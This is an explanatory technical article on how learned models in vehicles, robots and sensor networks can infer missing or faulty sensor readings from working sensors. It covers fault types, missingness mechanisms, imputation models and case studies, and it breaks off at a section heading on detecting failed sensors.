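# Graceful degradation of learned models when sensors fail: inferring missing inputs from the sensors that still work

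## What is lost when a sensor fails

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots act on sensor readings, and many use a learned model to turn those readings into a decision or an estimate. Engineers fit such a model to recorded data instead of writing its rules by hand, and it needs the same set of inputs every time it runs. Sensors break, ice over and get disconnected, so some of those inputs will eventually be missing or wrong. Graceful degradation means losing performance in proportion to what has failed, instead of failing completely. One way to achieve it is to infer the failed sensor's missing readings from the sensors that still work.

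In 2022, NASA used working sensors to make up for a failed one on its small Mars helicopter, Ingenuity. The helicopter no longer had enough energy to keep itself warm through the winter nights, and its electronics cooled to about −80 °C. During checks before the 29th flight, the team found that the inclinometer had stopped working. Håvard Grip, the chief pilot, explains in NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction* that the inclinometer is a pair of accelerometers used only to measure the direction of gravity while the helicopter stands on the ground. The flight software uses that direction to set its starting values for roll and pitch, which the navigation algorithms need before takeoff.

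When Ingenuity's inclinometer failed, the helicopter still had other accelerometers in the unit that tracks its motion in flight. These also sense gravity, so they can estimate its resting angle, though they weren't designed for that and are somewhat less accurate. The team sent up a software patch that intercepted the inclinometer's packets and replaced them with ones computed from the other accelerometers, and the navigation algorithms ran as before. Ingenuity then flew 179 metres in a little over a minute, according to Space Explored's *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (2022).

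The engineers had foreseen this failure and written that patch before the helicopter reached Mars. They knew which sensor could replace the failed one and the formula for converting one measurement into the other. A failure, or a combination of failures, that nobody prepared for is harder to handle.

### Too many combinations to plan for

A reading is the value, image or point cloud that a sensor delivers at one moment. A failure pattern is the set of missing inputs. Each input is either present or missing, so d inputs allow 2^d patterns.

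In *From Faults to Features*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate the sideways velocity of a racing car from 11 signals: engine speed, steering wheel angle, throttle, brake, forward and sideways acceleration, rate of turn, and the vertical acceleration at each corner of the chassis. Each input can be present or missing, which gives 2,048 possible patterns. One input is missing in 11 of them, two in 55 and three in 165. A team could design and test a response to each of the 11 patterns with one missing input and, with patience, to each of the 55 with two. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million patterns.

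Most of these patterns will probably never occur, but sensor failures often share a cause. One cable, one power supply or one sheet of ice can take out several sensors at once, and a calculation that assumes independent failures then badly understates the odds. If each of the 11 inputs were missing 1% of the time, independently of the rest, three or more would be missing together only about 0.016% of the time, and planning for only one or two missing inputs would seem sensible.

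Planning by hand works when there are few parts. In *Adaptive Error and Sensor Management for Autonomous Vehicles*, Frtunikj, Rupanov and colleagues describe a system in which the developer of each vehicle function writes its degradation rules in advance, as logical expressions over the state of its parts. Their example is a function that detects pedestrians and brakes, using a camera, a radar, a brake and a piece of software. Each part has two or three possible states, which makes 24 combinations. The developer has to write the rules because only the developer knows what the function needs. This is reasonable for four parts, but not for a network with dozens of inputs, whose developers often can't say what it needs from each one. *Diagnostic tolerance for missing sensor data* argues that conventional diagnostic methods have a related difficulty, running into combinatorial problems once they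 have to isolate faulty sensors as well as other faulty components.

### Seven kinds of fault

A missing input is only one of the things that can go wrong with a sensor. Brandt and colleagues list seven kinds of fault, drawing on earlier classifications in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications* (Balaban, Saxena and colleagues) and *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Jesus, Casimiro and Oliveira, 2017). In the table, x is the signal of a healthy sensor. The last column uses invented figures for a vehicle that measures the temperature of the road beneath it on a night when the road is at −2 °C.

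| Fault | What the sensor delivers | On a road at −2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x plus a constant | 2 °C, always 4 degrees too warm |
| Drift | x plus an offset that changes with time | right in the first year, 1 °C in the second |
| Stuck value | a constant C, whatever x is | 12 °C, day and night |
| Noise | x plus random error far larger than normal | anything from −9 to 5 °C, changing at every reading |
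| Outliers | x, with a large error at random moments | −2 °C, then once 31 °C, then −2 °C |
| Trimming | x inside a range, cut off or damped outside it | 0 °C, if the range ends at freezing |
| Scaling | x times a factor | −4 °C, if the factor is 2 |

These faults have ordinary physical causes, which Balaban and colleagues list by sensor type. Temperature sensors are vulnerable to several. A resistance thermometer, which infers temperature from the resistance of a platinum wire, can drift by several degrees a year after long exposure to heat. A thermocouple, which uses the voltage between two joined metals, reads too low when its bond to the surface decays, because the junction is then cooler than the surface. Corrosion of the junction can cause a bias, a scaling error, an intermittent fault or complete failure.

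The classifications differ on noise faults. Balaban and colleagues describe a noise fault as replacing the signal entirely with random values, whereas in Brandt and colleagues' classification the signal is still present under the noise, and averaging over time could recover some of it. Balaban and colleagues also describe intermittent faults, which come and go and can take any of the other forms. They consider these the hardest to track and diagnose.

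If each of 11 inputs is either healthy or faulty, there are 2,048 possible combinations. Distinguishing seven types of fault raises the number to about 8.6 billion, without counting different sizes of bias.

For a system handling the failure, the most useful distinction is between a silent sensor and one that reports false values. A silent sensor is easy to detect because an expected packet does not arrive. A false value arrives on time and in the right format. Some false values are obviously wrong, such as a road temperature of 31 °C in the middle of a winter night. Bias and drift are harder to detect because the readings stay within the normal range and still rise and fall with the true quantity. For example, a sensor on a frozen road might report a plausible 2 °C, and a driver relying on that reading would wrongly conclude that the road is not frozen.

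A failed sensor may keep sending data. Ingenuity's inclinometer went on sending what Grip calls "garbage packets", which the patch had to catch before it could replace them. Jesus and colleagues explain that communication protocols check each message for corruption and discard those that fail, so a wrong value becomes a missing one. This check catches damage in transit but not measurement errors, because a wrong measurement can arrive in an intact message.

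### Why a trained network can collapse

When a sensor fails, a neural network still needs a number in place of the missing reading, because its first layer multiplies every input by a weight and adds up the results. A common choice is zero or the average of that input in the training data. These are often the same, because engineers usually rescale each input before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes the mean zero. Brandt and colleagues call this replacement a standard fallback in technical systems.

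Suppose the average road temperature in the vehicle's training data was 12 °C, and the road sensor fails on a night when the air is at −10 °C and the road is at −8 °C. The inputs are rescaled so that the average becomes zero, so a zero in place of the missing reading represents a road at 12 °C. Roads at 12 °C and air at −10 °C are each common in the training data, but they never occur together. Training adjusted the network's weights until its outputs were right for the combinations in the data, but it did not constrain the output for this one.

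The effect of a wrong filled-in value depends on the model. Suppose a linear formula predicts braking distance and subtracts half a metre for each degree of road temperature. If the value filled in for a failed temperature sensor is 20 degrees too high, the predicted distance will be 10 metres too short. That is a large error, but it is proportional to the error in the input and easy to calculate in advance. In a network with many layers, the effect of one input depends on the values of all the others, so the same 20-degree error may change nothing or may produce a physically impossible output.

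The obvious remedy is to train on incomplete data, and many models already get a form of this when engineers blank out stretches of the input and train the network to restore them. Brandt and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the blanks are usually zeros or another fixed value, while real faults are mostly offsets and noise, which the training may not cover. They infer this from comparing the blanks with the fault lists, and a fault missing from the training won't necessarily make the model fail. In their own driving test, an estimator trained only on healthy sensors performed well when an input was stuck at its mean, but made large errors when the input had a bias. Object detectors that combine cameras with lidar, a laser scanner, can fail much more severely when the lidar stops sending data.

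### Why readings go missing

Anyone filling in a missing reading also has to ask why it is missing. Statisticians call the process that determines which readings go missing the missingness mechanism, and they sort such mechanisms into three classes that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Here M denotes the failure pattern, and X denotes the complete set of readings, including those the failed sensors would have delivered.

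Readings are missing completely at random when M does not depend on X, that is, when p(M | X) = p(M). For example, a connector on the road-temperature sensor might work loose after a certain number of hours, whatever the weather. *A Quality Control Methodology for Heterogeneous Vehicular Data Streams* lists network errors, faulty connections and low batteries among the common causes of missing sensor data, and many of these will produce readings that are missing completely at random.

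Readings are "missing at random", a confusing name, when the pattern of missing readings, M, depends only on readings that the system still has: p(M | X) = p(M | observed). For example, a battery-powered road sensor drops out more often on cold nights because batteries weaken in the cold, but the air thermometer still records the temperature. Among nights with the same air temperature, the dropouts don't depend on the road's condition.

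Readings are missing not at random if their absence depends on the values they would have had, even after accounting for the observed readings. For example, ice on the road can spread over a sensor and block it, so the sensor fails most often on icy roads, where its readings matter most.

Suppose the road is frozen on half of 1,000 nights when the air is at 1 °C. If the sensor fails on a quarter of these nights, whether or not the road is frozen, then 125 of the 250 missing readings come from frozen roads. The share is also half among the 750 remaining readings, so they are a fair guide to the missing ones.

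If ice blocks the sensor on 40% of the 500 frozen nights and 10% of the 500 others, the reading is missing on 200 frozen nights and 50 unfrozen ones. The road is then frozen on 80% of the nights without a reading, but on only 40% (300 of 750) of the nights with one. A model trained on the nights with readings would therefore estimate the risk during a dropout at half its true value, and more data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong estimate. The records alone can't reveal the error, because that would require the missing temperatures. Detecting it takes outside information, such as an engineer's knowledge that the sensor ices over.

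### Earlier answers

Control engineers first used spare sensors to deal with failures. Two sensors measuring the same quantity reveal a fault when their readings differ, but not which sensor is wrong. A third can settle that, but it adds expense, weight and bulk. Analytical redundancy replaces the spare sensor with a calculation that uses known equations to derive one quantity from measurements of others. For example, a car's rate of turn is roughly the difference in speed between its two rear wheels divided by the distance between them. If the right wheel moves at 10.15 metres per second, the left moves at 9.85, and the wheels are 1.5 metres apart, the car is turning at 0.2 radians per second, or about 11 degrees per second. The car can do without its turn-rate sensor as long as the wheels grip the road. *Aircraft Engine On-Line Diagnostics Through Dual-Channel Sensor Measurements*, by Kobayashi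 and Simon, uses a model of the whole engine, running on board the aircraft, as an "analytical third channel" beside two physical ones.

The method's estimates can only be as accurate as its equations. Jesus and colleagues note that the relationships can be very specific to one set of data, so that even a slight change to the system may require a lot of work, and that the calculations may become inefficient as the number of sensors grows. Some quantities have no usable equation. The temperature of a road, for example, depends on the air above it, but also on sun, shade, wind and what lies underneath, and a vehicle measures few of these.

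In the 1990s, Cynthia Ferrell worked on Hannibal, a small six-legged walking robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her *Failure Recognition and Fault Tolerance of an Autonomous Robot* explicitly requires graceful degradation, meaning that the robot should perform as well as its working hardware allows, even as failures accumulate. Ferrell uses virtual sensors, which are programs that estimate a physical quantity from several real sensors. One uses the angle of the shoulder joint, the movement of the ankle and the load on the leg to determine whether a foot is on the ground. Other programs compare each real sensor with its expected behaviour and with its neighbours, and mark it as broken after repeated disagreement. The virtual sensor then ignores the broken sensor and changes how it uses the others.

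With all three sensors working, Hannibal detects the ground quickly. With only the joint-angle sensor left, the leg has to stop completely before the program can detect the ground. Detection is still correct but slower, so the robot loses speed but keeps its footing. When a failure disables a whole leg, Hannibal switches to a gait that is stable without it. The broken leg's ground-contact signal is permanently set to "true", because the other legs would otherwise wait for it forever. This constant replaces a reading, as does the zero fed to a neural network, but Ferrell had worked out how it would affect the rest of the program.

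Ferrell tested the system by disconnecting wires while the robot walked, one sensor at a time, several together, and one after another in different orders. The system recovered from a wide range of failure combinations that nobody had programmed individually. It also handled the failure of a leg's local processor, which makes every sensor on that leg look broken at once. However, the tests covered only a few sensors on one leg, and Ferrell had supplied by hand all the knowledge of how those sensors relate.

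A learned model gets that knowledge from data, usually recorded while every sensor worked. Future of Life Institute's *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, the abstract of a research grant to Percy Liang of Stanford University, identifies this as a general weakness of machine learning. It argues that current algorithms assume similar conditions in training and use, and it lists "blacking out of sensors" among the things that break this assumption. It adds that such failures are often silent and hard to diagnose. Liang proposed to train models for a whole family of possible conditions instead of a single one, and to test during operation whether their assumptions still hold, with a fallback ready for when they don't. The grant page gives no year, but the grant very probably belongs to the round of 37 projects in Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*,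 most of which were due to start by September 2015. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, reprints the abstract and names the same funders, Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project.

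## Predicting the missing readings from the others

A model trained on records from when every sensor worked can estimate what a failed sensor would have read, which statisticians call imputation. The estimate may be excellent or nearly worthless, and a single number doesn't show which. A more informative model learns the conditional distribution p(missing | observed), which gives the probabilities of the missing readings given the observed ones.

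Nobody knows in advance which sensors will fail, so the model has to supply this distribution for every way of splitting the inputs into missing and observed. For the racing car, one such model would cover all 2,048 failure patterns.

### A road sensor fails in air at 3 °C

Suppose a vehicle measures the air temperature, A, and the road temperature, T. In its records, A has a mean of 8 °C and a standard deviation of 6 °C, while T has a mean of 6 °C and a standard deviation of 7 °C. Their correlation is 0.9, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 would mean that A determines T exactly. Suppose also that A and T together follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to two quantities. One night the road sensor fails while the air sensor reads 3 °C.

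To work out what this implies about the road, split T into a part that follows the air and a remainder, e, that doesn't:

T = 6 + b(A − 8) + e

For e to be uncorrelated with A, the slope b must equal the covariance of the two temperatures divided by the variance of A. The covariance is 0.9 × 6 × 7 = 37.8 and the variance is 36, so b is 1.05. In a Gaussian distribution, uncorrelated quantities are also independent, so knowing the air reading does not change the distribution of e. The mean of e is zero, and its variance is the road's variance minus the part that follows the air temperature, or 49 − 1.05² × 36 = 9.31. When A is 3, the road temperature is 6 − 5.25 + e, which has a mean of 0.75 °C and a standard deviation of √9.31, or about 3.05 °C.

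The same steps give the general formulas for one missing and one observed reading, with μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and ρ for the correlation:

mean of T given A = μ_T + ρ(σ_T / σ_A)(A − μ_A)

variance of T given A = σ_T²(1 − ρ²)

By the variance formula, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the uncertainty about the road temperature from 7 degrees to 3.05. A correlation of 0.5 would cut it only to 6.06, so the air thermometer would hardly help.

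For any number of sensors, Belghazi, Oquab and colleagues (2019), in *Learning about an exponential amount of conditional distributions*, give the matrix version. Here m stands for the missing readings and o for the observed ones, and each Σ is the block of the covariance matrix that belongs to the sensors in its subscript:

mean = μ_m + Σ_mo Σ_oo⁻¹ (x_o − μ_o)

covariance = Σ_mm − Σ_mo Σ_oo⁻¹ Σ_om

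With 11 signals, a Gaussian model has 11 means and 66 variances and covariances. Those 77 numbers are enough for all 2,048 failure patterns, because a new pattern only changes which blocks go into the formula.

Readings from real sensors often don't fit a Gaussian. On a clear winter morning, a shaded road might be at −3 °C and a sunlit one at 5 °C, with the same air above both. The distribution of T then has two peaks, and the mean of a Gaussian fitted to it falls between them, at a temperature the road rarely has. Distributions like this are the reason for using neural networks here.

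### One best guess, or an average over many

Suppose the vehicle's software warns of ice whenever the road temperature T is below 0 °C. If the road sensor fails, there are two ways to keep using the software. A plug-in prediction replaces the missing reading with the best guess, 0.75 °C, and runs the software once, which gives "no ice". An averaged prediction runs the software on many plausible road temperatures and averages the outputs, weighted by probability. Zero is 0.75/3.05, or about 0.25, standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian has 40% of its probability below that point, so the averaged prediction is a 40% chance of ice.

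| Air reading | Mean road temperature | Plug-in prediction | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 °C | −4.5 °C | ice | 93% |
| 0 °C | −2.4 °C | ice | 78% |
| 3 °C | 0.75 °C | no ice | 40% |
| 6 °C | 3.9 °C | no ice | 10% |
| 8 °C | 6 °C | no ice | 2% |

The plug-in output switches directly from "ice" to "no ice" at an air temperature of about 2.3 °C. Over 1,000 nights with the air at 3 °C, the road would be frozen on about 400, and the plug-in method would give no warning on any of them. The error comes from discarding the spread around the mean. A better estimate of the mean wouldn't fix this, because 0.75 °C is already the correct value.

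Sometimes the spread doesn't matter. With the earlier braking-distance formula, the errors above and below the mean cancel, and both methods give the same distance. This holds for any formula that is linear in the missing reading. It fails for curves and thresholds, which are most of what a neural network computes. If the vehicle needs 30 metres to stop on a bare road and 90 on ice, the plug-in prediction is 30 metres and the averaged prediction is about 54. (No actual road gives 54 metres either, so for some decisions the vehicle needs the probabilities themselves and not only an average.)

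Averaging takes computing time because a program usually draws random values of T from the conditional distribution, runs the model on each and takes the mean of the outputs. The estimated chance of ice would typically be off by 15 percentage points with 10 draws, 5 points with 100 and 1.5 points with 1,000. A simple ice warning can run 1,000 times in an instant, but a large network that processes camera images can't.

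### Training one network on every pattern

The obvious way to cover all patterns is to train a separate model for each, which is hopeless beyond a handful of sensors. Researchers instead train a single network with random masks, where a mask is a row of ones and zeros that marks which inputs are missing. Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Take a complete record, such as the air temperature, road temperature, humidity and wheel speeds at one moment.
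2. Draw a random mask and hide the readings it marks, putting zeros in their place.
3. Feed the network the remaining readings together with the mask.
4. Score the network by the probability it gave to the true values of the hidden readings.
5. Adjust the weights to improve the score, then start again with another record and another mask.

Training requires no manual labeling, because the correct values of the hidden readings are already in the record. Hiding inputs is also used to pretrain networks for other tasks. The network also receives the mask, which marks the missing readings, so that it doesn't mistake a gap filled with zero for a measured zero.

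With 30 inputs there are over a billion masks, so training can cover only a small fraction of them. Belghazi and colleagues therefore assume that the conditional distributions change smoothly from one mask to another, so that training on some patterns helps with the rest. They expect this in data with strong structure, such as images. If all the sensors were independent, the method would have nothing to learn. Ivanov, Figurnov and Vetrov (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder with Arbitrary Conditioning*, note that a model of this kind must be more precise for some patterns than for others, and that the probabilities with which the user draws the masks determine which. An engineer who knows that one cable serves four sensors can hide those four together more often.

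The published models differ mainly in what the network outputs. The simplest is the Universal Marginalizer, which Douglas and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is an ordinary feed-forward network that outputs a separate distribution for each missing input. This is enough when one sensor has failed, but when two have failed, it doesn't show how their readings are related. Suppose the vehicle had a road sensor under each front wheel and lost both, and each side has a 40% chance of ice. The chance of ice under both wheels is 16% if the two sides freeze independently and 40% if they always freeze together, but the separate distributions are the same in both cases.

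VAEAC, the model of Ivanov and colleagues, captures such links with a latent variable, a short list of hidden numbers that the missing readings share. One network takes the observed readings and the mask and outputs a Gaussian distribution over the hidden numbers. The program draws a sample from this distribution, and a second network uses the sample and the observed readings to output distributions for the missing readings. One sample might correspond to a clear, cold night and another to a cloudy one, but each time the network predicts both road temperatures for the same night.

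Training VAEAC requires a third network, which takes the complete record as input and proposes suitable hidden numbers. The training score increases with the probability that the model gives to the true missing readings, minus a penalty for the gap between the proposal and the distribution that the first network produced without those readings. This score is a lower bound on the log-probability of the missing readings, so VAEAC trades exact probabilities for fast sampling.

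The Neural Conditioner, by Belghazi and colleagues, uses two masks, one for the available inputs and one for the requested ones. An input can also be in neither mask, so d inputs allow about 3^d combinations of available and requested inputs, or 177,147 for the racing car. The network receives the available readings, both masks and some random noise, and outputs values for the requested readings. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these values from real ones, and the two train against each other. The trained network generates plausible readings but doesn't give their probabilities. To estimate the chance of ice, the vehicle would have to generate many road temperatures and calculate the fraction below zero.

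Li, Akbar and Oliva (2020), in *ACFlow*, get exact probabilities by restricting the network to steps that a program can run backwards. The road example needs only one such step, which draws z from a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and computes T = 0.75 + 3.05z. For a road at exactly 0 °C, running the step backwards gives z = −0.25, where the height of the standard curve is 0.387. Dividing by 3.05, because the step stretched the curve by that factor, gives a probability density of 0.127 per degree. ACFlow chains many such steps and uses a network to set them from the observed readings and the mask, so the final curve can have several peaks. Every step must be reversible and its stretching factor easy to compute, which rules out most ordinary network layers.

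A chain of this kind has no simple formula for its mean, which is a problem for a system that must output one best guess. Li and colleagues therefore add a second training score, which runs the mean of z through the chain and penalises the squared distance between the result and the true reading. They argue that the random draws stay as varied as before because this score affects only that one point.

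Strauss and Oliva (2021), in *Arbitrary Conditional Distributions with Energy*, drop the restriction on layers. Their model, ACE, predicts one missing reading at a time. If x1, x2 and x3 are missing, the chain rule of probability gives

p(x1, x2, x3 | observed) = p(x1 | observed) × p(x2 | observed, x1) × p(x3 | observed, x1, x2)

so a model that can handle any single missing reading can handle any group of them. For each reading, an unrestricted network assigns every candidate value an "energy", and a lower energy means a more probable value. To turn energies into probabilities, the program has to divide by a total over all possible values. ACE can only estimate that total, from a sample of candidates that a simpler network proposes. It therefore gives up exact probabilities, and drawing a complete set of readings takes one step per missing sensor.

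Strauss and Oliva report better results than ACFlow on standard benchmarks. They also found that a plain network that predicts one reading at a time, as a mixture of a few bell curves, easily beat the more complicated earlier methods. This plain network seems the sensible place to start for a vehicle with a few dozen numerical inputs. But they assume that readings go missing completely at random, which would not be true when ice blocks a road sensor.

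These models can estimate a missing reading only as well as the information in the observed readings allows. Ivanov and colleagues tested VAEAC by deleting half of all values, at random, from five public data sets. They measured the error relative to each input's standard deviation, so that filling in the average would score about 1. On measurements of white wine, VAEAC scored 0.85, and three other methods scored between 0.88 and 0.97. On a data set about yeast, VAEAC scored 0.94. The best method's error was therefore 6% to 15% lower than that of filling in the average. On a mushroom data set, a simple classifier reached 98% accuracy with VAEAC's estimates, compared with 92% with those from an older statistical method called MICE. The choice of model seems to matter less than how strongly the inputs depend on each other.

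### Averages without random draws

Some models, such as sum-product networks, can compute averages exactly. These networks build a distribution out of only weighted sums and products. To leave out a missing input, a program sets the terms for that input to 1 and evaluates the network once. The ratio of two such evaluations gives a conditional probability. Li and colleagues, like Strauss and Oliva, consider this structure a handicap because it limits the distributions the network can represent.

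Even with an exact distribution for the missing readings, the predictor may be too complicated to average exactly. Exact averaging is intractable even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, combined with one of the simplest distributions. In *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019), Khosravi and colleagues identified a pair of matching structures, one for the distribution and one for the predictor, that makes the exact average fast to compute when the output is a number. For classification, they could only approximate the average.

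If the output is one of a few classes, Bayes' rule can give the probability of each class without estimating the missing readings. Li and Oliva (2024), in *Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition*, train ACFlow separately for each class to give the probability of whatever readings are available under that class. In the road example, 20% of all roads in the records are frozen, so the odds of ice are about 0.24 to 1. Air at 3 °C is 2.8 times as common over frozen roads as over unfrozen ones. Multiplying the odds by 2.8 gives 0.67 to 1, or a probability of 40%, which matches the averaged prediction without requiring a guess at the road temperature.

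### The case for plugging in a value anyway

The comparison so far has been a bit unfair to plug-in values, because it fed estimates to software built for complete readings. Engineers could also put gaps into the training records, fill them in by some fixed rule, and train the predictor on the result. In *What's a Good Imputation to Predict with Missing Values?* (2021), Le Morvan and colleagues prove that with enough data and a flexible enough learner, this procedure leads to the best possible predictions for almost any filling rule, even a bad one.

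The road example shows why filling gaps with a constant can work. Suppose the rule is to fill every gap with 6 °C. A real road is almost never at exactly 6 °C, so that value works as a marker for "missing". If the gaps are random, 40% of the roads were frozen among the training records with air at 3 °C and this marker. A learner flexible enough to treat the marked records separately will output 40%, which is the averaged prediction, without modelling road temperatures. Real sensors round their readings, so 6.0 °C will sometimes be genuine, but a separate input that flags the gap solves that.

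The result also holds when the gaps aren't random. If ice blocks the sensor, the learner will pick up the higher risk from the marked records. A model trained only on the successful readings would miss that risk. For the learner to do this, someone must have recorded whether the road was frozen on the nights the sensor dropped out.

Learning to predict from estimated readings is hard in practice, even though it is possible with enough data, because the correct prediction can jump between nearly identical inputs. With the air at 3 °C, a measured road temperature of 0.75 °C means no ice, while an estimate of 0.75 °C means a 40% chance of it. Le Morvan and colleagues show that such jumps generally occur even when the imputation is perfect. They recommend training the imputation and the predictor together.

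The proof also assumes that failures in use follow the same patterns as those in training. If the training records contain no gaps, the learner takes 6 °C to mean a mild road and reports no ice. If the gaps in training were random but ice blocks the sensor in use, the learner still outputs 40% when the true figure is higher. So the theorem shows that plug-in values are not inherently inferior, but it doesn't cover failures absent from the training data. A model of the conditional distribution needs no examples of failures, as long as the relation between air and road stays the same and the failure carries no information about the road.

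### Weather stations and an underwater vehicle

A project at the University of Southern California (USC) shows what inference can achieve on real measurements. According to USC ISI's *Learning to Repair Failed Sensors*, the project is funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and aims to build long-lasting software that adapts when devices fail or are replaced. The software was intended for underwater vehicles. The team had no underwater data at first, so it used data from amateur weather stations instead, according to USC Viterbi's *What's Going On* (2017).

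*Learning to Adapt to Sensor Changes and Failures* (Shi, 2019) describes how the project learns a short list of formulas for predicting each sensor's reading from the others, rather than every conditional distribution. A statistical method called LASSO picks a small group of other sensors that predict the target well, and a neural network learns the formula. The program then looks for a second group that overlaps as little as possible with the first, then a third, and stops when the errors become too large. When a sensor fails, the program uses the most accurate formula whose inputs all still work. If three groups don't overlap, at least one of their formulas will still work after any two of their sensors fail, because each failure can disable only one formula.

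Shi trained simpler versions of these formulas on 2016 data from pairs of weather stations and tested them on data from 2017. The table compares their typical error (root mean square) with the error from simply substituting the readings of the most similar sensor available.

| Quantity | Similar sensor | Learned formula, one sensor lost | Learned formula, whole station lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°F) | 3.94 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
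| Humidity (percentage points) | 5.73 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Dew point (°F) | 3.89 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Wind speed (mph) | 8.24 | 5.24 | 6.13 |
| Wind gust (mph) | 10.81 | 6.71 | 7.35 |

The temperature error of 0.58 °F, about a third of a degree Celsius, is impressive but not surprising, because physics links temperature, humidity and dew point so tightly that any two nearly determine the third. The network has in effect learned a known equation. Wind speed isn't tied this closely to the other readings, and the estimates of it are off by more than 5 miles per hour. Anyone who cites the temperature result as evidence that a system can reconstruct failed sensors should also cite the wind result.

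The results in the last column are hard to believe. When a whole station failed, its readings had to be inferred from a station in a different region, and the regions include Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago. A thermometer in another city should predict the missing readings much less accurately than one nearby, yet the learned formula's error is less than a fifth of the similar sensor's. Somebody should repeat the experiment before relying on this result.

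For the underwater vehicle, Shi used simulated trips. The vehicle measures its velocity with a Doppler velocity log, which bounces sound off the seabed. When its reading of forward speed failed, the learned formula estimated it with an error of 0.60 metres per second, against 2.47 for the closest substitute. Shi then tested the formula in 40 more simulated missions, in which the forward-speed reading got stuck, became noisy, acquired a constant offset or did all three. The vehicle passed if it ended up within 75 metres of its destination, which it did 90% of the time. However, in the ten missions with a noisy sensor, it also passed without any repair, so a quarter of the tests provide little evidence about the method.

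MIT Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation of the same project avoided this weakness by counting only missions in which the unrepaired vehicle missed its target, according to *Software Adaptation for an Unmanned Undersea Vehicle* by Pfeffer, Wu and colleagues. They report that the vehicle adapted successfully to degraded sensors in this evaluation too. Shi, Li and colleagues later studied sensors that technicians replace with different models. In *Building survivable software systems by automatically adapting to sensor changes* (2021), they report 5.7% higher accuracy than the methods they compared.

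### Camera images from lidar

A temperature reading is a single number, but a camera image contains millions. A self-driving car that loses its camera still has the lidar's cloud of distance measurements, and Cortinhal, Kurnaz and Aksoy (2021), in *Semantics-Aware Multi-Modal Domain Translation*, generate a panoramic colour image from such a cloud. One network labels the lidar points by type, such as road, car or building. A generative network then translates this map of labels into the label map that the camera image would have produced, and a last step turns the labelled areas into a picture. Cortinhal and Aksoy (2023) extended the method to images that also contain the distance of each pixel, and proposed it as a fail-safe for autonomous vehicles.

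Cortinhal's doctoral work at Halmstad University in Sweden was about recovering missing sensor data so that a self-driving car doesn't have to stop. According to Agardson's *New technology improves self-driving cars during sensor failures*, the work had two surprising findings, that the label maps were useful and that synthetic data can help train driving systems.

It makes sense that labels help, because lidar records the shape of a scene quite well and shape is usually enough to tell a car from a wall. But lidar doesn't record colour. A generated image might show a traffic light in the right place with its green lamp lit, but the green would come from the training data, not from the street. The conditional distribution would be spread over red, amber and green, which a single realistic image doesn't show. A generated image is therefore a reasonable input for finding the road but a terrible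 one for deciding whether to cross a junction.

### When one failure spoils the other sensors' forecasts

A missing reading can also cause errors elsewhere in the system. California's highways have detectors that count passing vehicles, and forecasting models predict the traffic flow at each one. The more accurate models combine data from all the detectors. In *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors*, Shabanpour, Khademi and colleagues (2026) studied how failed detectors affect the forecasts for working ones.

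The model they examined converts each detector's recent history into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. It pools all the embeddings into one shared summary, which it uses in every forecast. When a detector fails and its training average replaces the missing readings, the model embeds this constant like any other history. The error then passes through the shared summary into the forecasts for working detectors.

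Shabanpour and colleagues compared the model with one that forecasts each detector from its own history alone, so one detector's failure can't affect the forecasts for the others. They measured errors only on detectors that kept working. The table shows how much lower the pooled model's error was than the separate forecasts' error, first with every detector working and then with half of them failed. The last column shows their own method.

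| Network | All working | Half dark, averages filled in | Half dark, embeddings predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (358 detectors) | 42.9% | −7.4% | 42.0% |
| PEMS04 (307 detectors) | 62.8% | 35.8% | 63.6% |
| PEMS08 (170 detectors) | 39.2% | 29.1% | 49.0% |

On PEMS03, a model that used the connections between detectors did much better than one that ignored them when all the detectors worked, but worse when averages replaced the missing readings. Tests on a complete network would not have revealed this.

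Their remedy, latent channel completion, predicts the missing embeddings instead of the missing readings. During training, it hides random detectors, predicts their embeddings from the others and compares the predictions with the real embeddings. The model is trained to forecast at the same time, both with and without hidden detectors. In use, the method fills in an embedding for each detector that the monitoring system lists as dark. To test this step, Shabanpour and colleagues switched it off in the trained model and filled in averages again. With half the network dark, the errors rose by 31–38%, so training with hidden detectors wasn't enough on its own.

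Ridge regression, a much simpler repair, also did well. It uses a linear formula to estimate each dark detector's readings from those of the working detectors. Compared with filling in averages, it cut the error by 38.5% on PEMS03 and 20.3% on PEMS04. Latent completion's error was 13.9% lower than ridge regression's on PEMS03 and 28.6% lower on PEMS04, so ridge regression achieved over four fifths of latent completion's error reduction on PEMS03 and about half on PEMS04.

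Shabanpour and colleagues attribute this to the embedding being smaller than the readings, and so less to predict. But in their settings the embedding is larger, with 512 numbers against 96 readings in a history. They also compare a neural network trained jointly with the forecasts to a linear formula fitted separately, and either difference could explain the gain.

The benefit depends on how closely the detectors are related. In a network of electricity meters, where pooling reduced the error by only 4.4%, completion made no measurable difference. An operator can check this in advance by comparing pooled and separate forecasts on complete data. On PEMS08, the forecasts unexpectedly improved when half the detectors stopped reporting. Some of the real readings may have made the forecasts worse, but each figure is an average of only two training runs.

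The failures were also simulated by choosing detectors at random, whereas a power cut would take out neighbouring detectors together, and neighbours are the best sources for inferring each other's readings. The method also needs a correct list of the detectors that have stopped reporting. It does not protect against a detector that keeps sending plausible but wrong values, and if the list includes working detectors, it will overwrite their data.

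## Finding out which sensor has failed

Before a system can infer missing readings, it has to know which readings to discard. To find a false but plausible reading, it usually has to compare the sensors with each other.

### Comparing each reading with its prediction

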